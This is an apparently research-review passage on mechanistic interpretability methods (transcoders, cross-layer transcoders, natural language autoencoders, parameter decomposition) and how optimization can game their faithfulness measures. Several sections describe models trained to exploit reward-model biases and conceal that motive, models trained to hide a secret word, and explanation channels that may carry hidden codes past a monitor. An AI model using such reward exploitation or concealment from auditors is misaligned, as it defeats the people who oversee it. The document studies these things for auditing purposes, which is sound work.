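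Language models probably memorize some of the text they see repeatedly. A latent that responds only to one famous sentence may therefore describe the model accurately, or it may be an artifact of the transcoder. The reconstruction error is low in both cases.

### Jacobian matching and how to cheat it

The extra latent gives the right output on p, but it responds wrongly when p changes slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.01, the layer's output becomes (1.01, 1, 1). With only the extra latent active, the transcoder's output becomes (1.01, 1.01, 1.01). A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. For the first three coordinates, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but the transcoder's has ones everywhere.

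Olah therefore adds a penalty to the training objective:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖² = sum of the squared differences between the two tables

Here six entries are wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing the whole tables would take an enormous amount of compute for a real model, so Olah multiplies both tables by a random vector and compares the two results, which gives the same penalty on average up to a constant factor. If each entry of the vector is randomly 1 or −1, the squared difference in the example is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is again 6.

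With this penalty, the memorizing latent disappeared, though the latents for the three coordinates in p remained slightly rotated.

But once the Jacobian is part of the objective, training can exploit it too. Olah observed latents with large weights and very negative constants, which are barely active but have a large effect on the Jacobian. For example, a latent computing ReLU(x₁ − 0.99) has a value of only 0.01 when x₁ is 1, so a penalty on the sum of the latents' values barely affects it. Yet it changes the Jacobian at that point as much as ReLU(x₁) would. A penalty on the number of active latents would be the same for both. Olah used a penalty that approximates this count, which helped significantly, and suggests also penalizing each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

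Olah also argues that a perfect match may be undesirable in a real model. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, activating the feature switches on all ten. Because those neurons are on, the layer responds strongly to changes in that feature and weakly to changes in nine other directions. Olah regards the weak responses as a side effect of superposition that a transcoder doesn't need to reproduce. Researchers therefore have no clear value to aim for, since a poor match is a warning sign but a perfect one may include responses that serve no purpose.

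### Transcoders for trained language models

Some evidence suggests that better reconstruction can come with a worse Jacobian match in real models. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, another preliminary update from Anthropic, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the Jacobian match for an 18-layer language model and found that it seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. Larger transcoders normally reconstruct better, so a researcher who chose transcoders by reconstruction would tend to choose the less faithful ones.

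Part of the mismatch comes from the transcoder's design. A transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, whereas an MLP can respond to many more. The update therefore proposes units that each apply a whole matrix to the input instead of writing a single direction. At the same sparsity, these units matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better, but each unit is harder to interpret.

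Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and training a linear map to correct the result. In Gemma 3 4B, this replacement predicted the model's outputs better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to lower KL divergence, which ordinary transcoder training does not do. Without the map, the neurons did badly on both measures.

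They found that some transcoder latents closely match a single neuron in both their read and write directions. In later layers these latents often account for more than half of all latent activity, and they supply most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. They are also much more stable across random seeds. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, 94% of the neuron-matching latents recurred in a second transcoder trained from a different seed, compared with about 9% of the others.

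The other latents still have meaning. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a latent that detects it. For 76% of the phrases, the best candidate responded to the phrase, whereas almost no neurons did. So a latent can have a clear meaning without corresponding to a step in the MLP's computation, which is the problem Olah described.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Each MLP output is a sum of eight known directions, so the directions a transcoder learns can be compared with the true ones. A transcoder with the same number of latents and the same sparsity had a reconstruction error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for an autoencoder. The average similarity between a true direction and the closest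 learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

This is good evidence that predicting an output from its input helps to find the right parts. Yet the transcoder's directions still differed considerably from the true ones, even though it missed only about 1% of the signal. The average counts every neuron equally, so much of the difference could come from neurons that are rarely active and hardly affect the error.

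A different mismatch appears in addition, which transcoders break down into many narrow latents, such as one for sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like rotation. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, reviewing circuit-tracing work from several laboratories, write that transcoders may match a model's answers on each prompt and still miss this overall structure. Olah distinguishes such a lack of simplicity, which makes a model harder to understand, from a lack of faithfulness, which makes the explanation false, but accepts that many problems involve both.

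### Latents that write to many layers

Tracing a circuit through ordinary transcoders, with one for each layer, often produces long chains of similar latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the per-layer transcoders show a path of seven latents that all represent Copenhagen. To shorten such chains, they trained cross-layer transcoders. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder still reads from one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

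predicted output of layer ℓ = Σ over layers k ≤ ℓ of (decoder from k to ℓ) × (latents of layer k)

The objective is the sum of all layers' reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty. On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain of seven with latents in the first layer. On a similar prompt, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

Drawing a chain of latents as one latent loses little if the model only repeats or amplifies a signal from layer to layer. But in the per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder doesn't show this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoder is unfaithful if the interaction also occurs in the model.

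The replacement score, one of the scores used to compare these transcoders, favours short paths. It is the share of influence from the input to the output that passes only through latents, not through reconstruction error terms. If latents supply 80% of the influence at every step, a two-step path keeps 0.8² = 64% of its influence within latents, and a four-step path keeps 41%. A transcoder that skips steps can therefore score higher even if its reconstructions are no better. The completeness score measures each step separately, so it doesn't favour short paths. On an example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

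### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests whether a cross-layer transcoder will skip a step that the model definitely takes. Georg Lange and colleagues began it as a one-week research sprint, and it also appears in the 2026 listings of ICML, a machine learning conference. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

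e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The same goes for c, d, g and h. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum is 2 only when both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Each of these values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no doubt about what the network computes or where.

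Lange and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both kinds reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. The second layer of the per-layer transcoder read e, f, g and h, as the network does. With enough pressure for sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder used no latents in the second layer, and its eight working latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected cases in which a XOR b or c XOR d is false, and canceled the corresponding outputs.

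Changing an intermediate value shows that the network and the cross-layer transcoder compute the answer differently. When a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, the values e, h and i are all 1. If an experimenter sets e to 0 between the layers, the sum falls to 1 and the network's answer changes to 0. The same change has no effect in the transcoder, because a latent has already written the answer directly from the inputs. The transcoder's circuit therefore shows the intermediate values as unused.

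This case also limits an argument for trusting transcoders. Olah expects mechanisms to diverge less when a replacement has to predict every layer's output. The argument works best for per-layer transcoders, which have to compute each layer's output from that layer's input in a single step. A cross-layer transcoder can compute each layer's output from a much earlier input. Here it gets both layers' outputs right without computing the second from the first.

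### Why extra decoders are almost free

The sparsity penalty explains why optimization would favor the lookup table. If the penalty counts active latents, a latent adds the same amount whether it writes to one layer or to twenty. An active first-layer latent can therefore also write a later layer's output without increasing the penalty, whereas a separate latent in the later layer would increase it.

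The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used does take account of how much a latent writes:

penalty = λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖all of the latent's decoders joined together‖ × its value)

Joining the decoders reduces the penalty for adding more of them. Four decoders of length 1 have a combined length of √4 = 2, not 4. The tanh function, which levels off at 1, reduces the penalty further. With λ, c, and every activation and individual decoder length set to 1, one latent that writes to four layers has a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96, while four latents that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05.

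Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the decoders' lengths separately, so that four decoders of length 1 would count as 4. They had not tried this, but a reader of their study had tried it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, and it made little difference to how active latents were distributed across the layers. This may be because of the tanh function. If the sum stays inside the function, a latent that writes to four layers still adds only tanh(4), or about 1, to the penalty.

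A lookup table usually needs many more latents than a calculation in steps, but the penalty applies only to the latents active on an input, so a larger dictionary does not in itself increase it. The dictionary's fixed size is a stronger limit on such shortcuts. Eight latents are enough for 16 inputs, but a table for a function of 20 independent true-or-false inputs could need a very large number, so the transcoder might have to learn the steps.

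### Early layers in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

If cross-layer transcoders move computation into earlier layers in this way, their first layers should have unusually many active latents. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small under matched conditions, with about 10,000 latents per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas the number was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders, which were trained jointly.

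They then traced circuits in Gemma-2-2B on a mixture of memorized texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. Every layer contributed about equally to the predicted token when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is less controlled than the one for GPT-2, because different teams trained the two sets of transcoders.

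Having many active latents in the first layer doesn't show that a transcoder has skipped any of the model's computation. If the model detects "Copenhagen" early and then only repeats the signal, one early latent that writes to every later layer is a good description. The pattern also varies between models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base with a fixed total of 360 active latents, which training could distribute freely over 36 layers. Some early layers received more than their difficulty would suggest, with 13.8 active latents in layer 3. Zhuo and colleagues consider this consistent with early latents being able to write to later layers while using little of the fixed total. But the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, among the layers that are hardest to reconstruct, and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. At least in this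 model, the transcoder did not move most of the computation to the early layers.

Lange and colleagues compared two explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT license, a software license it has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer circuit, one group of latents promotes forms of the word "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs. This circuit suggests that the model applies general grammar and adds a small memorized correction. The cross-layer circuit has no present-tense group. Its latents for "sell" connect mainly to early latents that identify particular words, so the prediction looks like pure memorization.

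Lange and colleagues found that the present-tense group of latents was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing these latents in the negative direction made the model continue the license with "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. Some general signal for tense can evidently affect the recited text, but the cross-layer circuit does not show it.

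The evidence is still indirect because nobody knows how Gemma recites the license. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder could be correct in showing memorization, and that the per-layer transcoder could be showing an intermediate step that Gemma doesn't perform. A second reader objected that the example shows only one missing latent. Lange replied that the objective makes such omissions systematic, but one license is not enough to establish how common they are.

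In a broader comparison, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed one layer of the 18-layer model and of its replacement in the same way, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over several layers. By this measure, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders were about equally faithful, which is some evidence against the claim that cross-layer transcoders are much worse. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones, even though their reconstruction was better. But the test averages over many disturbances, so a few important skipped steps might not affect the result much.

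### Whether a different route to the same answer matters

The reader who had asked about the toy model's behaviour on new inputs wanted to see values other than 1 and −1 for which the transcoder and the network give different answers. This reader cares about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should generalize, but argued that faithfulness requires more than generalization. Two models might both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one multiplies would be false for the other.

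The toy model illustrates Lange's point well because a one-step shortcut can match the network exactly for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. A single layer can compute the final answer with four latents, one for each true case, such as ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3). Within that range, each pair contributes at most 1 to the sum, so the answer is positive only when both pairs contribute, and the network's formula is then identical to the shortcut's. The transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained may not have these weights, and it could fail on fractions.

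The shortcut fails on larger inputs. For a = 0.25, b = −0.25, c = −1.5 and d = 1.5, the network's answer is 1 and the shortcut's is 0.5. Someone who doesn't expect such inputs could safely use the shortcut to predict the network's answers. But it would still mislead anyone who wanted to change the answer by editing e, or to find out whether the network computes a XOR b as an intermediate step.

Another reader doubted that the missing step mattered, since one layer could do the whole task. Lange replied that a one-layer account cannot be faithful to a two-step circuit, however well it reconstructs the outputs, because the purpose of such an account is to teach people how the model solved the task.

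The disagreement is much smaller if predictions about behaviour include what happens after someone changes a value inside the model. The two methods of multiplication give different answers when an experimenter alters a partial result, and the XOR shortcut fails when someone sets e to 0. On ordinary inputs alone, both explanations would meet the reader's standard. Researchers who want to correct a model's reasoning, or to check that it reasons at all, need the stricter standard.

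## Natural language descriptions that are false but reconstruct activations well

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation directly in English, so researchers don't have to name latents first, as they do with a dictionary or transcoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it to check Claude models before release. The autoencoder's descriptions often contain false statements. In a later experiment, an autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one even though nearly every claim in its descriptions was false.

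### From activation to text and back

The autoencoder consists of two language models, both based on the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and outputs a vector. Training minimizes

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

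where h is the activation (scaled to length 1), z is the verbalizer's text, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words. In the versions for public models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.3, training favors the first, even if only the second is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues remark that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

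The text is readable because of a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 summarized snippets of text by listing the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict the next words. The researchers trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to this style. Explained variance was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while explained variance went up.

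### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested autoencoders for three Claude models on five tasks in which they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, but some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification task. The researchers acknowledge that a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tasks can therefore show that one autoencoder is better than another, but not that the descriptions contain anything a reader wouldn't learn from the text.

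In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, harder questions. It had to guess a blogger's age, when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and with almost every phrasing, Qwen guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal information that a model represents but does not report.

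All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving but two scores fell, one for identifying a book's period and one for naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a math problem. They suggest that this information may help reconstruction too little, so the verbalizer replaces it with information that helps more. If so, this is a Goodhart effect, since the same objective improved the descriptions at first and later made them less useful.

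### Steering, training data and a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked individual explanations by other means. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of its activation at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, reconstructed an activation vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half of the time.

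In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would be rewarded. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief that influences Claude's choice.

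In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker interpretation. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The state could then be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, rather than a belief. The subtraction also cancels whatever the two versions have in common, so the experiment tests only the edited words. The explanation of the couplet included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt, and the rabbit experiment could not have exposed this error.

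Inspecting the training data provided a more independent check, because the data had played no part in producing the explanations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations kept referring to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. One success does not show how often such leads are right.

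Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, also tested it on a model with a known flaw. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and had trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to discover this motive without seeing the training data. The paper reports that agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

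The verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept. Its explanations might therefore reflect what it had already learned instead of what the activation contained. But autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases and not the general idea of reward-model bias, which suggests that the activation matters too.

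Better evidence on this point comes from models trained to conceal a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes twelve such models, made by training three versions of each of four base models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers had been trained only on the base models, so they could not have learned the secret words in advance, but their explanations named the right word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. All three versions of a base model received the same prompt, so the verbalizer could not have obtained the word from it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model trained to hide the word, and recovered the word from the difference for most of the models they tried.

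### How little a false claim costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

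Claims that recur in the explanations of neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also raises the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to test individual claims. Among false claims, those related to the text help reconstruction more than unrelated ones, so the objective can reward false claims that are related to the text. Anthropic recommends reading explanations for their themes and confirming any important finding by another method.

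Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how strongly a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B responds to a single false claim. Denamganaï fed different texts to the reconstructor and compared its output with the original activation. The verbalizer's own explanation produced a closer reconstruction than an explanation of another activation in all 320 comparisons. But it beat a version of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With just 35 conversations in the second comparison, that result is statistically compatible with chance.

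In one case, the only change to the explanation was from "trademark" to "copyright". On average, such a change increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees. That angle was already about 22 degrees, and using an explanation of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Training therefore provides very little incentive to correct one wrong detail in an otherwise suitable explanation.

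The 60.2% figure may exaggerate the problem, because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. If the original claim was already false, the change replaced one false claim with another, and there was no reason to expect the original to give a better reconstruction. This could have happened often, since other researchers found few true claims in a similar autoencoder's explanations.

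### A warm start on false statements

Zhang and Turner tested how much an autoencoder depends on the summaries in its warm start. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary summaries by Claude and another on summaries that Claude was told to make false. For example, the false summary of an announcement for a Latin American textile workshop described a craft from Portuguese fishing villages. The rest of the training was the same.

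Claude then judged the claims that the two verbalizers made about 1,000 new texts. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody knows what is true of the activation. Denamganaï also reports the main figures.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |
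| Explained variance at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |

After reinforcement learning, the two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but the second verbalizer's claims were still less truthful, with 99.3% of them implausible. Someone who saw only the explained variance would have considered the two autoencoders about equally good.

The decline from 21% to 7.6% in the ordinary run is at least as worrying, because no one had tried to make that autoencoder fail. It also conflicts with the steady rate of false claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Claude. One possible reason is that Qwen's explanations became more specific during training. "A home fitness program for elderly people" may be wrong in several ways and still give the reconstructor more information than "a text about exercise", which is easy to get right. If so, the share of true claims could have fallen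 while the explanations became more informative.

Two other experiments supported the method. In the first, Zhang and Turner ended every summary in the warm start with a remark that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat the remark, but it disappeared from all explanations within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. In the second, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for instance by comparing a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, only 0.6% did.

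A bias in the warm start therefore doesn't necessarily survive training. But training may have removed the remark about Carthage because it didn't help reconstruction, rather than because it was irrelevant to Qwen's computation. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false claim that varies with the activation can help, so the same training might preserve it.

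### The last token

Zhang and Turner propose two reasons why false explanations reconstruct activations so well. One is that a small true part of each explanation provides most of the information used in the reconstruction. Even when Claude was supposed to write only false statements, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. A model's activation at a token depends heavily on that token, so the quotation alone could be very informative.

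Explanations from autoencoders for public models usually describe the kind of document in the first paragraph, quote or explain the surrounding passage in the second, and discuss the final token in the third. *Some observations about nla explanations* reports that removing the third paragraph from explanations of Gemma 3 12B's activations increased the reconstruction error much more than removing the first two together.

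The reconstructor had always seen a final paragraph during training, so part of the damage might come from the unfamiliar format. Zhang and Turner avoided this problem by training a new autoencoder on summaries that contained only the last paragraph. It reached an explained variance of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary autoencoder, which had trained for more steps. Bazzani and Mossing replaced the explanation with the last 12 tokens of the text. A reconstructor trained on only these tokens reached 0.64, while a full autoencoder that received activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8.

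These figures suggest that much of a typical score reflects the immediate wording of the text. Someone using an autoencoder to find hidden plans or suspicions is interested in the rest of the score, so an increase from 0.64 to 0.70 might matter more than its size suggests. But the increase might also come from explanations that quote the text better.

### False claims as a code

The other proposed reason is that the false claims carry information about the activation. Suppose a model reads only recipes, football reports, contracts and poems, and the verbalizer consistently describes them as texts about sailing, banking, gardening and astronomy. Every description is false, but the reconstructor can learn that "sailing" means a recipe and reconstruct the activation as well as it would from a true description.

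Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's preference for an animal from number sequences the other model wrote. Claude's false statements might similarly depend on the text in a systematic way. In one of their measurements, which fits this idea, the verbalizer's prediction loss after the warm start was 1.43 for false summaries and 1.39 for ordinary ones, so it predicted the false summaries from the activations almost as well. But both kinds of summary share a format and usually quote the last word, which could explain much of the similarity in loss.

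*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) describes an earlier case of explanations acting as a code, in methods that train two models together. A selector reads a whole input and keeps a few parts of it, and a predictor tries to infer the label from those parts alone. The predictor's success is meant to show that the selected parts explain the label, but the predictor can also succeed because the selector encodes its own prediction in which parts it keeps. For instance, the selector might keep the first word of every positive film review and the second word of every negative one. The predictor can then recognize a positive review from the position of the remaining word, even if that word is "the".

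Their remedy, the EVAL-X score, evaluates the selections using a predictor trained on random parts of inputs, so the predictor could not have learned the selector's code. The equivalent for language autoencoders would be a reconstructor trained only on accurate descriptions. It would have learned that "sailing" refers to boats, so it should do badly at reconstructing the activations for a recipe from a description about sailing. But a separately trained evaluator may still miss some codes, as Hsia and colleagues showed for EVAL-X.

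Researchers have also looked for hidden codes by rewriting explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing an explanation, reordering its points or translating it into French reduced explained variance only slightly. When Denamganaï had an outside model paraphrase explanations, the reconstruction typically changed by only 2.1% as much as it did when another activation's explanation was used. These results are good evidence against a code in the choice of words. The evidence on word order is less clear, because shuffling an explanation's words changed the reconstruction about seven times as much as paraphrasing did. Denamganaï concludes that any private convention between the two models concerns word order, but shuffling also destroys much of a sentence's ordinary meaning. The paraphrasing tests also don't rule out a code in the meaning of false claims, because paraphrases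 preserve that meaning. For example, "This text is about sailing" and "the passage concerns boats" are both false for a recipe, and a reconstructor could learn to treat them alike.

Zhang and Turner also tried a warm start on exact quotations of the last 64 tokens. The verbalizer quoted badly at first, but the autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.67 after reinforcement learning. Its explanations were invented passages, often with a suitable theme or tone and the right last word. For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote an introduction to a paleo cookbook. Zhang and Turner are not very confident in this quick experiment, but it suggests that quite different kinds of text can reach about the same score.

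The two reasons could both be true. Swapping the first two paragraphs between explanations while keeping the last paragraph in place would help separate them. If reconstruction error barely changed, the last paragraph would be supplying most of the information used for reconstruction. A large increase in error would mean that the false claims in the first two paragraphs also carry information.

### True of the text and true of the activation

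Zhang and Turner used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents. Anthropic used 100,000 documents for the same model and reached an explained variance of 0.75 instead of 0.70, so more data might also improve truthfulness. Zhang and Turner report that Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced much more truthful descriptions than their own, even though its explained variance was only 0.61. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details were judged true. The two autoencoders describe different models, so their explained variances are not strictly comparable.

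A more basic limitation is that Claude checked the claims against the text, but the explanations are supposed to describe activations. The word "rabbit" was not in the couplet's first line, so a strict judge could count it as an invention, although the steering experiment suggests that the model was planning to use it. Conversely, a claim can be true of the text but absent from the activation. Still, hidden thoughts are unlikely to explain why 99.3% of the second verbalizer's claims were false of the text.

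The percentages also understate how informative the explanations are. For a blog post about exercise machines, both verbalizers identified the last token and the general topic, exercise, but got details wrong. The ordinary one called the post marketing for rehabilitation, and the other called it a book.

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only whether an explanation identifies an activation, not whether it describes what the activation does. Quoting the last word of the text can identify an activation without describing it, just as a name can identify a person. An explanation that is true of the text can also identify an activation without describing what it does. The experiments with secret words show that explanations can contain more than identifying information, but they don't show that reconstruction reliably rewards the additional content.

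Questions about what an activation does are harder for the method. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and looked at the ones it got wrong. They tested whether the explanations could show which of these mistakes the hint had caused. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their improvements to the method raised it substantially. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about how the model would have answered without the hint, in which case better training of the autoencoder would not help.

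### Rewarding accuracy directly

An obvious fix is to reward true claims as well as good reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing first penalized false claims throughout training. This reduced the number of false claims, but apparently by making the explanations vaguer. For an announcement about a Korean language program that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. The verbalizer trained with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". The second description has fewer errors but is less informative than it could have been.

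The researchers got better results by adding the reward only for a final 50 steps and giving correct claims more credit when they were also specific. The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially, while vagueness, as rated by Claude, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the explanations became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

Claude based this reward on the text and several possible continuations. Claude could not check claims about the model's inner state this way, so those claims did not affect the reward. Training on checkable claims might make the uncheckable ones more accurate too, but it might also improve the verbalizer's accuracy only on claims that a judge can check.

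## Parameter decomposition trained against adversarial ablations

Another response to a gamed score is to make it harder to game. Researchers at Apollo Research and the AI company Goodfire developed parameter decomposition, which trains an explanation to keep working while a second optimizer searches for ways to break it. Unlike the methods described so far, it splits up the network's weights instead of its activations.

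### Splitting weights into parts

A layer transforms activations by multiplying them by matrices of weights. Parameter decomposition writes each matrix as a sum of much simpler ones:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + ...

Each part has rank one, so it reads a single direction v and writes a single direction u. Given an activation x, it outputs (v · x)u. If x is at right angles to v, the output is zero, so removing the part makes no difference on that input. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

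A transcoder replaces a layer with a different kind of function, whereas any selection of these parts is a set of weights that the original network could have had. But there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, and most of them mean nothing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore train the parts towards four aims:

- Parameter faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights. Any remaining difference counts as an extra part, which has to be removable on every input.
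- Minimality: as few parts as possible are important on any one input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the important parts are enough to produce the model's output, whatever happens to the others.
- Simplicity: each part does as little as possible. Without this aim, the whole model could count as one part.

A separate network predicts each part's importance at each token, from 0 to 1, and training pushes these values down.

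### A lookup table that passes the weak test

Most circuit searches test an explanation by removing all the unimportant parts at once and comparing the output with the model's. A bad explanation can pass this test through cancellation, as happened with Drori's kind of pruning, or by acting as a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate part for every input in the training data. Each part reproduces the model's output on its own input and counts as unimportant on all the others.

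Suppose the model multiplies its input by a single weight, 3, and the data contain 100 inputs. The decomposition has 100 parts, each equal to 3, plus a balancing part of −297, so the total is 3. On each input, one part is important, and it gives exactly the right answer when all the other parts are removed. The decomposition scores perfectly on reconstruction and minimality, but it contains no information about how the model works beyond its outputs.

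The stronger demand is that every selection of parts that includes the important ones should reproduce the output, even if it includes some of the others at partial strength. The lookup table fails immediately, because leaving a second part in place doubles the answer to 6. In general, each part's strength can take any value

strength = g + (1 − g) × r

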